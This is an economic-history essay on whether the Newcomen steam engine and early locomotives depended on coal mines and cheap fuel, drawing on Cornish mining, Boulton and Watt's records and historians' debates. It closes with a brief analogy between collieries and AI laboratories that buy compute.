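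After allowing for transport, soil and terrain, the odds that a parish would get an engine were about nineteen times as high if it had coal. Among parishes in the same county, the odds were still about twelve times as high, so differences between counties in industry or the quality of their engineers do not fully explain the link between engines and coal.

Parishes near a turnpike road, a navigable river or a canal were also more likely to have an engine. Water transport made coal cheaper away from the pits, which would have encouraged people to burn it in engines. It also made other goods cheaper to move, so a mill owner might have chosen a site by a canal whatever fuel the engine burned.

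Satchell and colleagues could map only 1,688 of the 2,268 engines in their version of the list. Mike Gill, an expert on mining history, located most of these, so engines at mines may have been easier to place than engines at mills. That would make coal look more important than it was.

The draft's engine counts for each parish are also too high. It reports an average of 8.3 engines in each of 297 parishes, or nearly 2,500 in total, more than the list contains for the entire century. A misread column may be responsible. According to Satchell's 2020 notes, the column numbers the engines at each site in the order they were built, but the notes to the earlier map define it as the number built there that year. Under that definition, the ninth engine at Byker colliery on the Tyne would count as nine engines. The error would not affect the finding about which parishes had at least one engine.

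A parish with coal had cheap fuel and, very often, a pit to drain, so even this finer map cannot separate the two explanations. Separating them requires evidence from places with deep, wet mines and expensive coal.

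## Cornwall and the Continent, where coal was dear

Pole judged that Cornwall, with its tin and copper mines, needed the steam engine as much as any part of England, but the county had no coal. A Cornish mine could buy the same Newcomen engine as a colliery near Newcastle, but it had to bring its coal by sea from South Wales. Comparing the two helps to separate the effect of cheap coal from that of a deep, wet mine. Mines on the Continent provide a few more cases, though they differed from British collieries in more ways than the price of fuel.

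### The engine at Wheal Vor

The first Newcomen engine may have been at a tin mine rather than a coal mine. Nuvolari thinks it highly likely that it was built in 1710 at Wheal Vor in Cornwall, two years before the engine near Dudley.

The evidence for the engine is thin. Pole found it mentioned in an 1824 paper by a Mr Carne, who could not tell whether it was Newcomen's or Savery's. Pole thought it was Newcomen's, because Savery by then had a share in Newcomen's better engine and little reason to promote his own. But Pole dated it to shortly before 1714 and thought it was a trial that followed the first engine in the Midlands. *Engines and Steam Technologies*, from the body responsible for the Cornish mining World Heritage Site, dates it to between 1710 and 1714, and the Dudley engine would be earlier for most of that range.

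The engine worked for only about four years, according to *Wheel Wreck*, a history by the Cornish maritime archaeology society CISMAS, and one historian dates the mine's closure to 1715. Grace's Guide quotes a tradition that the earliest Cornish engines, at Wheal Vor and nearby Balcoath, burned turf. If so, Newcomen's first customers avoided the price of coal by using another fuel. The same account puts the pumps at a depth of 50 or 60 fathoms, about twice the depth at Dudley, which would have been ambitious for a first attempt.

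If the 1710 date is right, the first engine was not at a colliery, but collieries were still the first to buy engines in any number. Newcomen lived in the next county, so a Cornish tin mine was a natural place to try the invention, whatever the price of coal. The next Cornish engine that Pole could find was at Wheal Fortune in 1720, by which time collieries in the Midlands and the north-east already had several.

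### The price of coal in Cornwall

*Power & Profit* (O'Sullivan 2021), a study of Boulton and Watt's Cornish business, reports that in 1777 the partners valued the coal at Chacewater, a copper mine near Truro, at just over £2 11s a wey. A wey was 64 bushels, or about 2.7 tons at 94 pounds to the bushel, so the coal cost roughly 19 shillings a ton. Large coal at Griff then sold for 8s 4d to 10s at the pithead, and the salt makers near Newcastle had once paid little more than 2 shillings for poor coal.

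Earlier in the century, Cornish mines had also paid a duty on their coal. The government had taxed coal carried by sea since the reign of William III, but not coal that travelled only by land. The economist J. R. McCulloch, whom Pole quotes, put the duty at half of what the coal owner received. Pole adds that the duty on one engine's coal came to nearly £350 a year.

A duty bill of £350 a year is probably too high for an early engine. If coal cost 5 shillings a ton at the pit, the duty by McCulloch's proportion would have been 2s 6d a ton, and £350 would have paid the duty on 2,800 tons. An engine like the one at Dudley would have burned about 970 tons a year, on which the mine would have owed around £120. This was still a heavy charge on top of the coal, the freight and, until 1733, the royalty to the patent holders.

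In 1741, after the Cornish mines petitioned Parliament, it granted them a refund (a "drawback") of the duty on coal burned in engines that drained tin and copper mines. Someone had to swear before a customs officer that the mine had used the coal for this purpose, and the collector then returned the money. Pole says that many engines immediately came into the county. Mines that had closed because they could not be drained reopened, and others went deeper.

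Pole relied largely on William Pryce, a Cornishman who published a book on mining in 1778. Pryce counted only one engine in Cornwall in about 1740 and more than sixty built over the next thirty-six years. More than half of the sixty had since been enlarged or rebuilt to cope with deeper workings.

The change was probably less sudden than it appears from Pryce's numbers. Nuvolari, using the national list of engines, finds that Cornwall had already acquired some by 1733. Both may be right, since the list records when owners built engines and Pryce may have counted only those still working. But the refund alone can't easily account for sixty engines, since it took perhaps a few shillings off a ton of coal that still cost 19 shillings in 1777. Savery's patent had also expired, and copper was one of the fastest-growing industries in Britain. The expiry wasn't enough on its own either, if Pryce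 was right that Cornwall still had only one engine seven years later. Most likely the refund made engines worth having at mines where they had previously fallen just short.

### Why metal mines bought engines anyway

Pryce, quoted by Pole, wrote that the engine let miners sink shafts twice as deep as any other machinery allowed. William Borlase, who described Cornwall in 1758, thought few mines had more water than an engine could handle. The only objections he reported were the cost of building an engine and its "vast consumption of coals".

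Pole repeats Pryce's estimate that every large engine burned £3,000 worth of coal a year. Boulton and Watt's figures suggest this was true of the biggest. They estimated that two old engines doing the work required at Chacewater would burn six and a half weys of coal a day, or about £3,050 worth a year each. At the Chacewater price, each of the two engines tested in 1778 at Poldice, another copper mine, would have burned about £1,700 worth a year. At 2 shillings a ton, coal for even one of the larger engines would have cost only about £320 a year.

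A mine with rich ore under the water could afford such a bill. Copper sold for around £80 a ton in the 1780s, so £3,000 was the value of about 38 tons, before mining and smelting costs. A colliery could never have spent that much to reach coal worth 5 or 10 shillings a ton. Poorer metal mines could not afford it either. Pole says that as the workings went deeper, the coal often cost as much as the mine would otherwise have made in profit, and O'Sullivan finds that many owners had engines that were unprofitable to run.

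Cornish engineers therefore had a strong reason to save fuel. According to Pole, they made the fireplace smaller and then larger again, led the flame around the boiler in a spiral or through it in tubes, and built boilers of granite. They also tried to raise steam with waste heat from the furnaces that roasted and smelted the ore. Pole considered all these attempts failures. The engineers did better with the cataract, a small water clock that held the piston at the top of the cylinder between strokes. Nuvolari explains that it let a large engine run slowly when there was little water to lift, and Smeaton copied it for engines elsewhere.

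Smeaton found an average duty of 7.1 million in his survey of Cornish engines, which Nuvolari dates to 1779. Allowing for the heavier Cornish bushel, that is about 26 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, compared with 30 around Newcastle ten years earlier.

Even this small gap may be due to the high quality of Welsh coal and the great size of many Cornish engines rather than to better engineering. On a visit that Pole dates to 1770, Smeaton made notes on eighteen Cornish engines, eight of which had cylinders between 60 and 70 inches across. Cornish owners paid several times as much for coal as a colliery did, yet they got at most an eighth more work out of each pound of coal. Careful firing and better boilers could save only a limited amount of coal because the engine cooled its cylinder at every stroke.

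### Watt's best customers

Cornwall was therefore the best market in Britain for an engine that kept its cylinder hot. Boulton and Watt received their first Cornish order in 1776, and over the next quarter-century they put up 49 pumping engines in the county's mines. The historian Jennifer Tann, quoted by Nuvolari, found that Cornwall provided more than 40 per cent of the firm's business between 1777 and 1782.

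The partners estimated that one of their engines at Chacewater would burn two and a half weys of coal a day, while two atmospheric engines doing the same work would burn six and a half. The four weys saved each day would be worth £3,090 over a working year of 300 days, and the partners' third would be £1,030. A former agent of the mine told Pole that it had paid £1,000 a year, in monthly instalments of £83 6s 8d, so the estimate seems to have become the actual charge. With coal at 2 shillings a ton, the same saving would have been worth about £320 a year, and the partners' share only £107.

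But in 1775 Smeaton had already replaced two engines at Chacewater with an atmospheric engine that had a 72-inch cylinder and was the most powerful in existence. He reported that it did seven units of work on the coal the other two had needed for four. At that rate, it would have burned about 3.7 weys a day doing the work in the partners' estimate. Watt's engine would then have saved only 1.2 weys a day, worth about £940 a year, which is less than the mine paid for the right to use it. Smeaton may have overstated his own engine's performance, but the mine's real saving was still probably much smaller than the one in the contract.

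Boulton and Watt earned more from Cornwall than from anywhere else. Their receipts there peaked at £9,241 in 1786, according to O'Sullivan, though Boulton had hoped for £12,000. When they began to sell engines for driving mills, Watt calculated that each would bring in no more than £20 a year.

### Did saving coal make the mines profitable?

O'Sullivan argues that Boulton and Watt greatly overestimated how much their engine added to the mines' profits. In their monthly tables for a new engine at Poldice in 1785 and 1786, they assumed that an atmospheric engine would have burned three to four times as much coal to do the same work. But no atmospheric engine of the time could have done that work, and the owners would have closed the mine before letting the cost of coal for one ruin it. The new engine therefore didn't save them that money.

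The owners still had to pay a third of the saving, so for an engine that burned a quarter of the standard amount of coal, the payment equalled its entire coal bill. O'Sullivan calculates that the full charge on the new Poldice engine would have been 80 to 100 per cent of its coal costs, but by then the owners had bargained the partners down to a fixed and somewhat lower payment.

In O'Sullivan's account, mine owners ordered Watt engines mainly because they expected to sell more copper. In 1779 the Royal Navy decided to sheathe the hulls of its whole fleet in copper to protect them from shipworm and weed. Slave traders were doing the same, and the East India Company had been buying more copper throughout the 1770s. To meet this demand, the mines had to go deeper, which required more pumping power.

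Demand for copper then fell. The government restricted exports of sheet copper in 1780, to keep it from the French navy, and the East India Company's purchases collapsed. By March 1782 some of the most successful Cornish mines had stopped their engines, and by April the county had no new orders for Boulton and Watt. Later that year several copper-sheathed warships sank, and the navy suspended sheathing until it had a safer kind of bolt. Orders for engines resumed in 1784, after the export restrictions ended and the navy began sheathing again. Orders depended on the demand for copper over these two years, since the engines were no less efficient and the mines still needed as much pumping.

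Cornwall also had a rival that hardly needed engines, because miners on the island of Anglesey, in north Wales, dug copper ore near the surface. Output there roughly tripled between 1777 and 1786. Thomas Williams, who ran the largest mine, told Boulton in 1781 that his company could sell copper at £50 a ton without a loss, while the Cornish mines needed £80. Boulton helped to set up a cartel in 1785 to raise the price, but it was left with large stocks of unsold metal. By 1787 every major Cornish mine but one was making heavy losses. That October about 400 miners marched on Truro in protest, because the owners were switching off the engines their jobs depended on.

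This evidence explains when Cornish owners bought and ran engines better than it explains which engine they chose. An owner who was hopeful about copper could have ordered another atmospheric engine. At Poldice, the coal for the Watt engine and the full charge for using it would have cost about half as much as the coal for an atmospheric engine doing the same work. The price of copper decided whether a deep mine was worth draining, and the price of coal then made Watt's engine the obvious way to do it. O'Sullivan's point about Poldice strengthens the case for fuel economy in one respect. If an atmospheric engine would have bankrupted the mine, the deeper ore was worth mining only because Watt's engine used less coal.

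### The engine reports

Cornish orders to Boulton and Watt ceased when the patent expired in 1800. Mine owners were relieved to stop paying for the coal savings, and Nuvolari says they neglected their engines for about ten years. Then in 1811 a group of mine managers appointed a fellow manager, Joel Lean, to inspect the engines and publish a monthly report. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's design, its duty and how the men worked it. The managers wanted to find out which methods saved the most coal and to make the engineers compete.

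The gains in efficiency were large. At Dolcoath, a copper mine, the three pumping engines had duties of 13, 8 and 8 million when Lean first inspected them. By 1827, according to his son John, they had reached between 30 and 45 million. The mine's coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, even though it had added two winding engines and a steam mill for crushing ore. A slight drop in the price of coal accounts for little of the saving. Across the county, the average duty rose from 28 million in the early 1820s to more than 50 million by 1844, and the best engines passed 100 million.

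Publishing the figures only partly explains the improvement. Just as the reports began, the Cornish engineers Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf were introducing high-pressure steam, which kept pushing the piston as it expanded. Trevithick did not patent the engine he built at Wheal Prosper mine in 1812, so anyone could copy it. Nuvolari also links the improvement to the growth of the mines, because each new engine was a chance to try a change. When the industry declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, although the reports continued until 1904. Bridget Howard, a historian whom Nuvolari cites, suspects the reports were really meant to promote Woolf's engine. Even if they were, rival engineers could learn from them.

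Engineers elsewhere could read the reports too, but their response depended partly on the price of coal. Most manufacturers in Lancashire, where coal was cheap, kept their low-pressure engines until the 1840s. In France, where it was dearer, factories had installed some 300 of Woolf's engines by 1824, according to a contemporary estimate. Lancashire manufacturers also waited because some engineers there refused to believe the Cornish figures.

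### Engines on the Continent

The first engines abroad were built within about ten years of the one at Dudley. By the early 1720s one was working near Liège, in a coal-mining district, and the later engine at Fresnes in northern France also drained a colliery. Both mines could burn their own coal, so they were more like British collieries than Cornish mines.

Another early engine, built in about 1722 at Königsberg, now Nová Baňa in Slovakia, burned wood to pump water from a precious-metal mine. It faced competition from the water-powered pumps of the *Stangenkunst* as well as fuel costs, so it provides little evidence of the effect of fuel prices alone.

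The clearest failure was in Sweden. Marten Triewald had built several engines near Newcastle before putting one up in 1728 at Dannemora, an iron mine north of Uppsala. It ran, but it kept breaking down, and the mine dismantled it in 1734. According to Nuvolari, the historian Svante Lindqvist blames the size of the cylinder. At 36 inches across, it was close to the largest anyone had tried, with nearly three times the piston area of the Dudley engine. A wider cylinder needed a boiler, pipes and valves to match, but builders in the 1720s were still finding the right proportions by trial and error, and Triewald got them wrong.

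The inventors had been more cautious. They refused to supply a 33-inch cylinder to the owner of Byker colliery on the Tyne because they did not believe a boiler could provide enough steam for it. Merchants and Mechanics quotes Triewald, who blamed the refusal on their false ideas about boilers. He was right, but being right may have made him too confident about the rest of the engine.

In 1746 Pool mine in Cornwall had an engine with a cylinder about as wide as Dannemora's, and by 1758 another Cornish mine had one of 70 inches. Both mines had to pay to bring in every ton of coal by sea, so a large cylinder and expensive fuel did not doom such an engine everywhere. Dannemora lacked the experience that British builders gained in the twenty years after its engine was built. The engine's failure discouraged Swedish mines from trying steam again, so they did not benefit from that experience.

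| Place and date | What happened | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wheal Vor, between 1710 and about 1715 | Engine ran for about four years | Unclear; the mine may have closed |
| Cornwall, 1720s and 1730s | Mines built few engines | Cost of coal, including the duty; royalties until 1733 |
| Dannemora, 1728–1734 | Engine kept breaking down | Design |
| Cornwall, 1782 and 1787–1788 | Owners stopped working engines | Weak demand for copper |

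### Fuel, water and ore

Cornwall separates the need for drainage from the price of fuel more clearly than the county and parish statistics do. Its mines were deep and wet and its coal was expensive, yet they bought dozens of atmospheric engines, so cheap fuel was not essential. But most Cornish mines bought their engines a generation later than the coalfields did, and they turned to Watt's engine much more readily once it was available. Cornwall acquired 56 Watt engines by 1800, against 20 in Northumberland, which had more than twice as many atmospheric engines. If only drainage had mattered, the two counties should have made more similar choices.

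The comparison does not separate the price of fuel from the value of the mineral being mined. Copper was valuable enough to pay for coal at 19 shillings a ton, so expensive fuel probably discouraged other mines more than it did Cornish ones. A fairer test would be a deep, wet mine with expensive coal and low-value ore. Most such mines would have stayed flooded, and mines that never bought an engine do not appear in lists of engines. The foreign cases are too few to make up for this missing evidence, and the engine at Dannemora failed before anyone could learn whether a reliable one would have paid for its fuel.

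## Whether the steam engine needed the coal mine

Cornish mines ran steam engines with no coalfield nearby, but the engines burned coal mined in South Wales. The Cornish example therefore doesn't settle whether steam power could have started without coal mines.

People who say the steam engine needed the coal mine may mean any of three things: that flooded collieries with cheap fuel made the engine worth inventing, that collieries kept a poor engine in use until engineers could improve it, or that without coal mines nobody would have developed steam power at all. One can believe that collieries gave Newcomen a market without believing that nobody would have built a steam engine otherwise.

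### Whether it paid to invent the engine

The economic historian Robert Allen makes the best-known case that collieries made the engine worth developing in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010). He starts from the cost of turning an idea into a working machine. Scientists had already shown that air pressure could drive a piston, but building a reliable engine still took years. Newcomen took about twelve, if *Merchants and Mechanics* is right that the experiments began in 1700.

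Suppose development costs *D*, and the inventor can license *n* engines at a profit of *r* each. The work pays only if

n × r > D

Edmonstone colliery paid a rent of £80 a year. At that rate, one engine would bring in £800 over ten years, and fifty would bring in £40,000. An inventor with only a handful of possible customers might never recover the cost, however useful they found the engine.

Allen argues that only Britain had enough customers for the engine. Because of coal, it had the largest mining industry in Europe, and its coal mines had cheap fuel. Allen quotes Desaguliers, who wrote in 1744 that colliery engines burned "the Refuse of the Coals, which would not otherwise be sold". Some of this refuse did sell, but it was still about the cheapest fuel in the country.

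Allen's wider theory is that high wages and cheap energy made it profitable in Britain to invent machines that used coal and capital in place of labour. For the steam engine, the number of mines may have mattered more than these prices. Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, points out that Allen explains the difference between England and Belgium by the small size of the Belgian coal industry. A mine near Liège had a Newcomen engine by the early 1720s, so at least one owner there thought it worth buying. But Belgium probably had too few such mines to repay the cost of inventing the engine.

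Profitability explains the timing of inventions less well. Crafts uses Allen's own figures to show that the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before James Hargreaves invented it. British collieries also had cheap slack and too much water well before 1700. Allen accepts that something else had to change first, and argues that for the steam engine it was science.

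### Science, landlords and bad pumps

Europeans had been experimenting with steam long before Newcomen. According to *Innovation and Technological Diffusion* (2016), a history of the early steam engine by Kitsikopoulos, Italian translations of the ancient writer Hero of Alexandria, who had described a globe spun by steam, appeared from 1547. In 1601 Giambattista della Porta of Naples described a device, little more than a toy, in which steam pressed on water and forced it up a pipe. Experiments between 1640 and 1660 then established that a vacuum could exist, and Kitsikopoulos argues that the modern steam engine would not have emerged without this discovery.

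This is convincing for Newcomen's engine, which made a vacuum at every stroke. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, goes further, arguing from the engine that the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without seventeenth-century science. The engine alone cannot support such a broad conclusion. The historian Donald Cardwell, quoted by Nuvolari (2026) in *Innovation as economic history*, thought the new textile machines contained nothing that would have puzzled Archimedes.

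Mines also played some part in the science behind the engine. Allen says that Galileo first suspected that air had weight while studying mine drainage, because suction pumps would not lift water more than about thirty feet. Any deep mine could have raised that problem, whether or not it produced coal.

Kitsikopoulos considers Britain a very unlikely place for the steam engine to have been invented, since much of the early work was Italian and French, and offers several reasons why it happened there. One is that Henry VIII's break with Rome freed the country from Catholic and Cartesian teaching, both of which denied that a vacuum could exist. But Evangelista Torricelli, who invented the barometer, worked in Catholic Italy, so the teaching cannot have prevented the discovery of the vacuum, though it may have made people slower to use it.

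Henry also seized the monasteries' land, much of which passed to private landlords. Kitsikopoulos thinks these landlords were far keener than the monks to drain the mines beneath it. This fits Allen's theory well, since both explain the invention by what mine owners stood to gain.

Kitsikopoulos's last reason, which competes with Allen's, is that British mines needed something new because they had failed to copy the better pumps used in Germany and around Liège. Liège also had coal and mines to drain, but nobody there invented the engine. Allen would attribute this to the small number of mines, and Kitsikopoulos to the good pumps. A mine near Liège soon bought an engine, which suggests that the local pumps were not good enough for everyone, but one purchase is weak evidence.

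If flooding in mines was the main reason for the invention, a tin mine could have prompted it as easily as a colliery. Newcomen lived near the Cornish tin mines and may have built his first engine at one of them. But Cornwall had few engines before the 1740s, so an inventor who relied on metal mines would have found few customers in the first thirty years.

### Who could make it work

The economic historian Joel Mokyr puts more weight on skills and knowledge. According to Crafts, Mokyr thinks prices may affect which problems inventors work on but do not determine how much they invent. Pseudoerasmus' *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* (2016) reports Mokyr's related objection that invention was too widespread in British society to be explained by incentives alone.

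Mokyr (2021) argues in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* that Britain's main advantage was its skilled craftsmen, who could build and repair what others had designed. Watt complained in a letter that the main obstacle to putting up engines was "always the smith work". Employers on the Continent hired British mechanics throughout the eighteenth century, while their own engineers came to Britain to learn its methods.

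Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, tested the idea by comparing English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and being near coal explained little. This is a problem for Allen's theory, but it is weaker evidence about the steam engine. *The Last Crusade*, an essay on the research, reports that the study measured industry by textile employment in 1831 and 1851, and many early textile mills ran on water power. It measured skill by the number of men over 60 in certain trades in the 1851 census. They would have been apprentices in about the 1790s, when the first engine at Dudley was already about eighty years old.

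Mokyr names mills and coal mines as two of the main sources of skilled workers, and says that mining gave engineers unusually hard problems. Collieries may therefore have helped steam power by training people as well as by supplying cheap fuel. Metal mines also trained people. Arthur Woolf, who later improved the high-pressure engine, worked in Cornish mines.

Allen and Mokyr disagree less about Newcomen than they seem to. Both separate great inventions from the small improvements that follow, but Crafts shows that they draw the line in different places. Allen includes the expensive work of making the idea practical in the great invention, which therefore responds to prices. Mokyr includes only the new idea, which owes little to prices, and counts the practical work as improvement, which does respond to prices. On either definition, Newcomen's twelve years of development were the part that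 depended on having customers. Crafts and Nuvolari both think the two explanations may turn out to be complementary.

### Rome and the single path

The historian Bret Devereaux (2022) makes a stronger claim about coal in *Collections*, where he asks why the Roman Empire had no industrial revolution. He answers that Britain's began through a chain of circumstances that Rome lacked. Britain had cleared most of its forests, so from the sixteenth century people increasingly heated their homes with coal. Once miners had used up the coal near the surface, they had to dig deeper, and the pits flooded. The mines then needed pumps, and they were the one place where fuel was cheap enough to run a very wasteful engine. Improved engines could later drive the new spinning machines.

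Devereaux argues that the engine's first users had to be coal mines. An engine at an iron or gold mine would have been uneconomic because carrying fuel there cost too much, and one burning local timber would soon have used up the nearby trees. The Romans did drain deep mines, but mostly for precious metals, and they burned far more wood than coal.

The claim that the steam engine needed a coal mine is too strict, since Cornish mines paid to bring in coal and the mine at Königsberg burned wood. Still, Rome's lack of deep coal mines better explains why it did not develop the engine than its lack of cannon does. Devereaux says that the Romans could not have made the cylinder without the skills Europeans had gained from casting cannon, unless they used bronze, but Newcomen's early cylinders were brass and did not have to hold high-pressure steam.

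Jason Crawford, in The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, objects to treating Britain's path as the only one. Crawford argues that people were solving problems in so many fields at once that the period's progress does not look like a lucky accident of geology. He finds it implausible that the world would still be pre-industrial three hundred years later, or a thousand, if Britain had had little coal. Rome failed to industrialise because it lacked far more than coal mines, including cast iron for machines, printing and an experimental method.

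Devereaux and Crawford are partly answering different questions. Devereaux explains why industry grew when and where it did, while Crawford asks whether it would have come eventually by some route. Devereaux admits that other routes are possible but has not seen a plausible one. Crawford does not describe one in detail, and offers the long rise in world output as evidence of a deeper process. That rise includes the effects of Britain's coal, so it cannot show what would have happened without that coal.

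*Romae Industriae*, another reply to Devereaux, says that the Romans had plenty of coal and many uses for rotary power, such as grain mills, sawmills and bellows. But the early engine could only pump, so a Roman who had one would still have needed a flooded mine with fuel close by.

Britain might have partly industrialised without steam. Von Tunzelmann estimated that in 1800 water and wind could have replaced every stationary steam engine in Britain at a cost of about 0.2 per cent of national income. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, notes that the estimate relied on a count of 1,330 engines. Later research nearly doubled that count, which might raise the estimate to about 0.4 per cent. Bottomley objects that some work needed steam whatever the price. For example, the owner of a deep pit with no stream nearby might have had to abandon the coal.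 Still, the small estimates give Crawford's view some support, at least up to 1800.

This evidence does not show whether anyone would have developed steam power. Some historians think someone else would soon have built the engine if Newcomen had not. Aubrey Burstall, quoted by Rochelle Forrester, believed this because Papin very nearly had. L. T. C. Rolt, whom Forrester also quotes, called the engine a "staggering advance" for one person to make. Even if Burstall was right, another inventor would still have had the same flooded collieries as customers.

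Removing the collieries changes much more, because Cornwall would also have lost its fuel. Bottomley notes that wood has about half the energy of coal and that people have to collect it over a wide area. An engine like the one at Dudley burned perhaps 970 tons of coal a year, so it would have needed about 1,900 tons of wood. If an acre of managed woodland yields two tons a year, this one engine of five and a half horsepower would have needed nearly a thousand acres. A few rich mines with forests or peat bogs might have paid for this. Steam power without coal mines was probably possible, but it would have spread very slowly until someone invented an engine that burned much less fuel.

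### Who improved the engine, and for whom

Collieries certainly kept the engine in use. Britain had built about 540 atmospheric engines by 1775. Collieries had two-thirds of the engines listed for 1750. If they bought that share throughout the period, everyone else bought only about 170 engines, or fewer than three a year. Ironworks would probably not have learned to cast large cylinders for so small a trade.

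Colliery owners wanted more power at a lower price. By the 1760s the engine at Walker colliery had about twelve times the piston area of the one at Dudley, and builders had replaced brass cylinders with cheaper iron ones. These changes let owners drain deeper pits, but they did not in themselves save coal.

Engines' coal consumption per horsepower-hour fell slowly while collieries were the main customers. Allen gives 44 pounds for an early engine in 1727 and 3 pounds for the efficient engines of 1847. The engines Smeaton assessed around Newcastle in 1769 averaged about 30 pounds. On these figures, consumption fell by about 0.9 per cent a year up to 1769 and about 2.9 per cent a year afterwards. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for a single engine, the second is an average, and the third is for some of the best engines of their time. But the difference is large, and most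 of the later saving came from people working for customers who paid more for coal.

| Improvement | Where the work began | Important early users |
|---|---|---|
| Larger iron cylinders | Ironworks | Collieries, later Cornish mines |
| Smeaton's better proportions | A London waterworks and Smeaton's home | Long Benton colliery, Chacewater copper mine |
| Watt's separate condenser | Glasgow University | Cornish mines, with some collieries |
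| High-pressure steam for pumping | Cornwall | Cornish mines |

The collieries contributed to Smeaton's work by providing engines to measure and a customer for his improved design, but his method came from elsewhere. Nuvolari describes how Smeaton had already tested model water wheels to find which design worked best, without needing to know why. Mokyr treats Smeaton as an exemplary practical experimenter.

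Collieries also contributed to the Watt engine. Watt began by repairing a model Newcomen engine that belonged to the university in Glasgow. The university probably would not have owned one if the engine had not been widely used. Watt's first backer, the industrialist John Roebuck, wanted a better engine to drain coal mines near the Firth of Forth.

Allen says that the engineers who improved the engine reduced its use of every input, including coal, even though coal was cheap in Britain. But coal was not cheap in Cornwall, where engineers made the greatest savings. Mokyr's point that firms try to cut all their costs explains little here, because a colliery burning slack it could not sell had almost no fuel cost to cut.

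Cheap fuel seems to have both helped and slowed the engine's improvement. It kept hundreds of engines at work, which supported the builders and gave Smeaton and Watt a machine to study, but it also left most owners with little reason to save coal. The engine came to use less coal because it also had users for whom coal was expensive. It might have become much larger and stayed nearly as wasteful if collieries had been the only customers. Without collieries, the remaining owners would have had more reason to save coal but far fewer engines to learn from, and nobody can say which would have mattered more.

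### Locomotives at the collieries

The steam locomotive also spent its early years at coal mines. Devereaux notes that locomotives worked there from 1804 to around 1825, before they were efficient enough for general use. Like the pumping engine, the locomotive may have had its first trial away from the mines. Trevithick ran one on rails in 1804 at Penydarren, an ironworks in South Wales, but soon gave up on the idea.

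Most of what followed happened near Newcastle. According to *The Rail Revolution*, a history of the early railways, Christopher Blackett, the owner of Wylam colliery, had a copy of Trevithick's locomotive built but realised its five tons would wreck the colliery's wooden rails. He used it as a stationary engine and relaid the track in cast iron. In the 1810s the colliery's manager, William Hedley, and its foreman smith, Timothy Hackworth, tried again. Their first locomotive was too weak. The second, Puffing Billy, was strong enough but kept breaking the rails. The third spread its weight over eight wheels and worked.

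Other collieries were making similar attempts. At Middleton, near Leeds, John Blenkinsop and Matthew Murray built a locomotive with a toothed wheel that gripped a rack beside the track. It pulled up to 30 wagons at three miles an hour. George Stephenson, who looked after the engines at Killingworth colliery, finished a locomotive called Blücher in 1814. Merchants and Mechanics says it could pull 30 tons at four miles an hour.

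Cheap coal helps explain why these experiments took place at collieries, but not why so many came at once, since collieries had always had cheap coal. *The Rail Revolution* points to the cost of horses. During the wars with France, the army needed horses and Britain was cut off from European trade. In the 1810s oats cost at least 50 per cent more than in the 1790s. If feed made up half the cost of keeping a horse, that alone would have raised the total by a quarter. A locomotive could then burn more coal, or break down more often, and still be cheaper than horses.

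Farmers and road carriers also paid more for horses, but they did not build locomotives. Collieries had advantages besides fuel. They already had railways, they moved heavy loads along the same route every day, and they employed men who understood steam engines. An ironworks with its own railway had much the same advantages. The evidence cannot separate the effect of cheap coal from that of having rails.

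The locomotive improved faster at collieries than the pumping engine had. The builders at Wylam used two pistons, which gave a steadier pull. George Stephenson sent the used steam up the chimney, which drew air through the fire and produced more power. This "steam blast" also tended to suck burning embers out of the firebox, wasting fuel. His son Robert reduced the problem in 1829 by running many narrow tubes through the boiler of the Rocket, which was built for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a carrier of passengers and general goods. As with pumping, an important fuel saving came from work for a customer other than a colliery.

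Speed also mattered to the railway, though colliery owners had hardly considered it when they hoped for a cheaper replacement for a slow horse. The Rocket could reach thirty miles an hour, and the Liverpool and Manchester carried 445,000 passengers in 1831. The early locomotives owed much to the collieries, but their later success depended on speed and on the stronger wrought-iron rails that John Birkinshaw introduced in 1820.

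The Newcomen engine and the steam locomotive are weak evidence for a general rule that new technologies develop where their fuel is cheap. Both come from one industry, and the second depended on the first, since Stephenson learned about steam by tending colliery engines. Both are also famous successes. Histories of steam give much less space to machines like William Brunton's of 1813, which pushed a vehicle along on metal legs. Without a record of the wasteful machines that collieries tried and dropped, or kept for years without improving, nobody can tell how often cheap fuel led to better ones.

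## What AI costs the laboratories that make it

AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend on compute, the processing capacity of the chips on which they train and run their models. Running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code, is called inference, and every run uses compute.

AI laboratories use their own models to help build better ones, much as collieries burned their own coal to pump out water so that they could dig more coal. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as fully automating that work.

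Journalists already call compute a fuel, as Wheatley (2026) does in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. The comparison with collieries does not seem to be established, so it has to rest on what is known about each business. It is inexact, because a colliery dug its own coal and used an engine designed by someone else, while a laboratory designs its own engine, the model, and usually buys the compute that fuels it.

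Some AI developers mainly rent their compute from other companies, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter essay on AI company accounts, reports that payments to Microsoft made up about 81 per cent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025. Google is closer to a colliery, since it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

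### What corresponds to slack

Slack, or small coal, was cheap for collieries to burn because mining produced it anyway and few people would pay to cart it far. The equivalent for an AI laboratory would be a resource that costs the laboratory less than it costs outsiders and has no other good buyer.

Compute does not meet the second condition, because chips have many other possible users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The laboratory xAI rented its spare chips to Anthropic, according to the newsletter *Anthropic is Winning*. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month.

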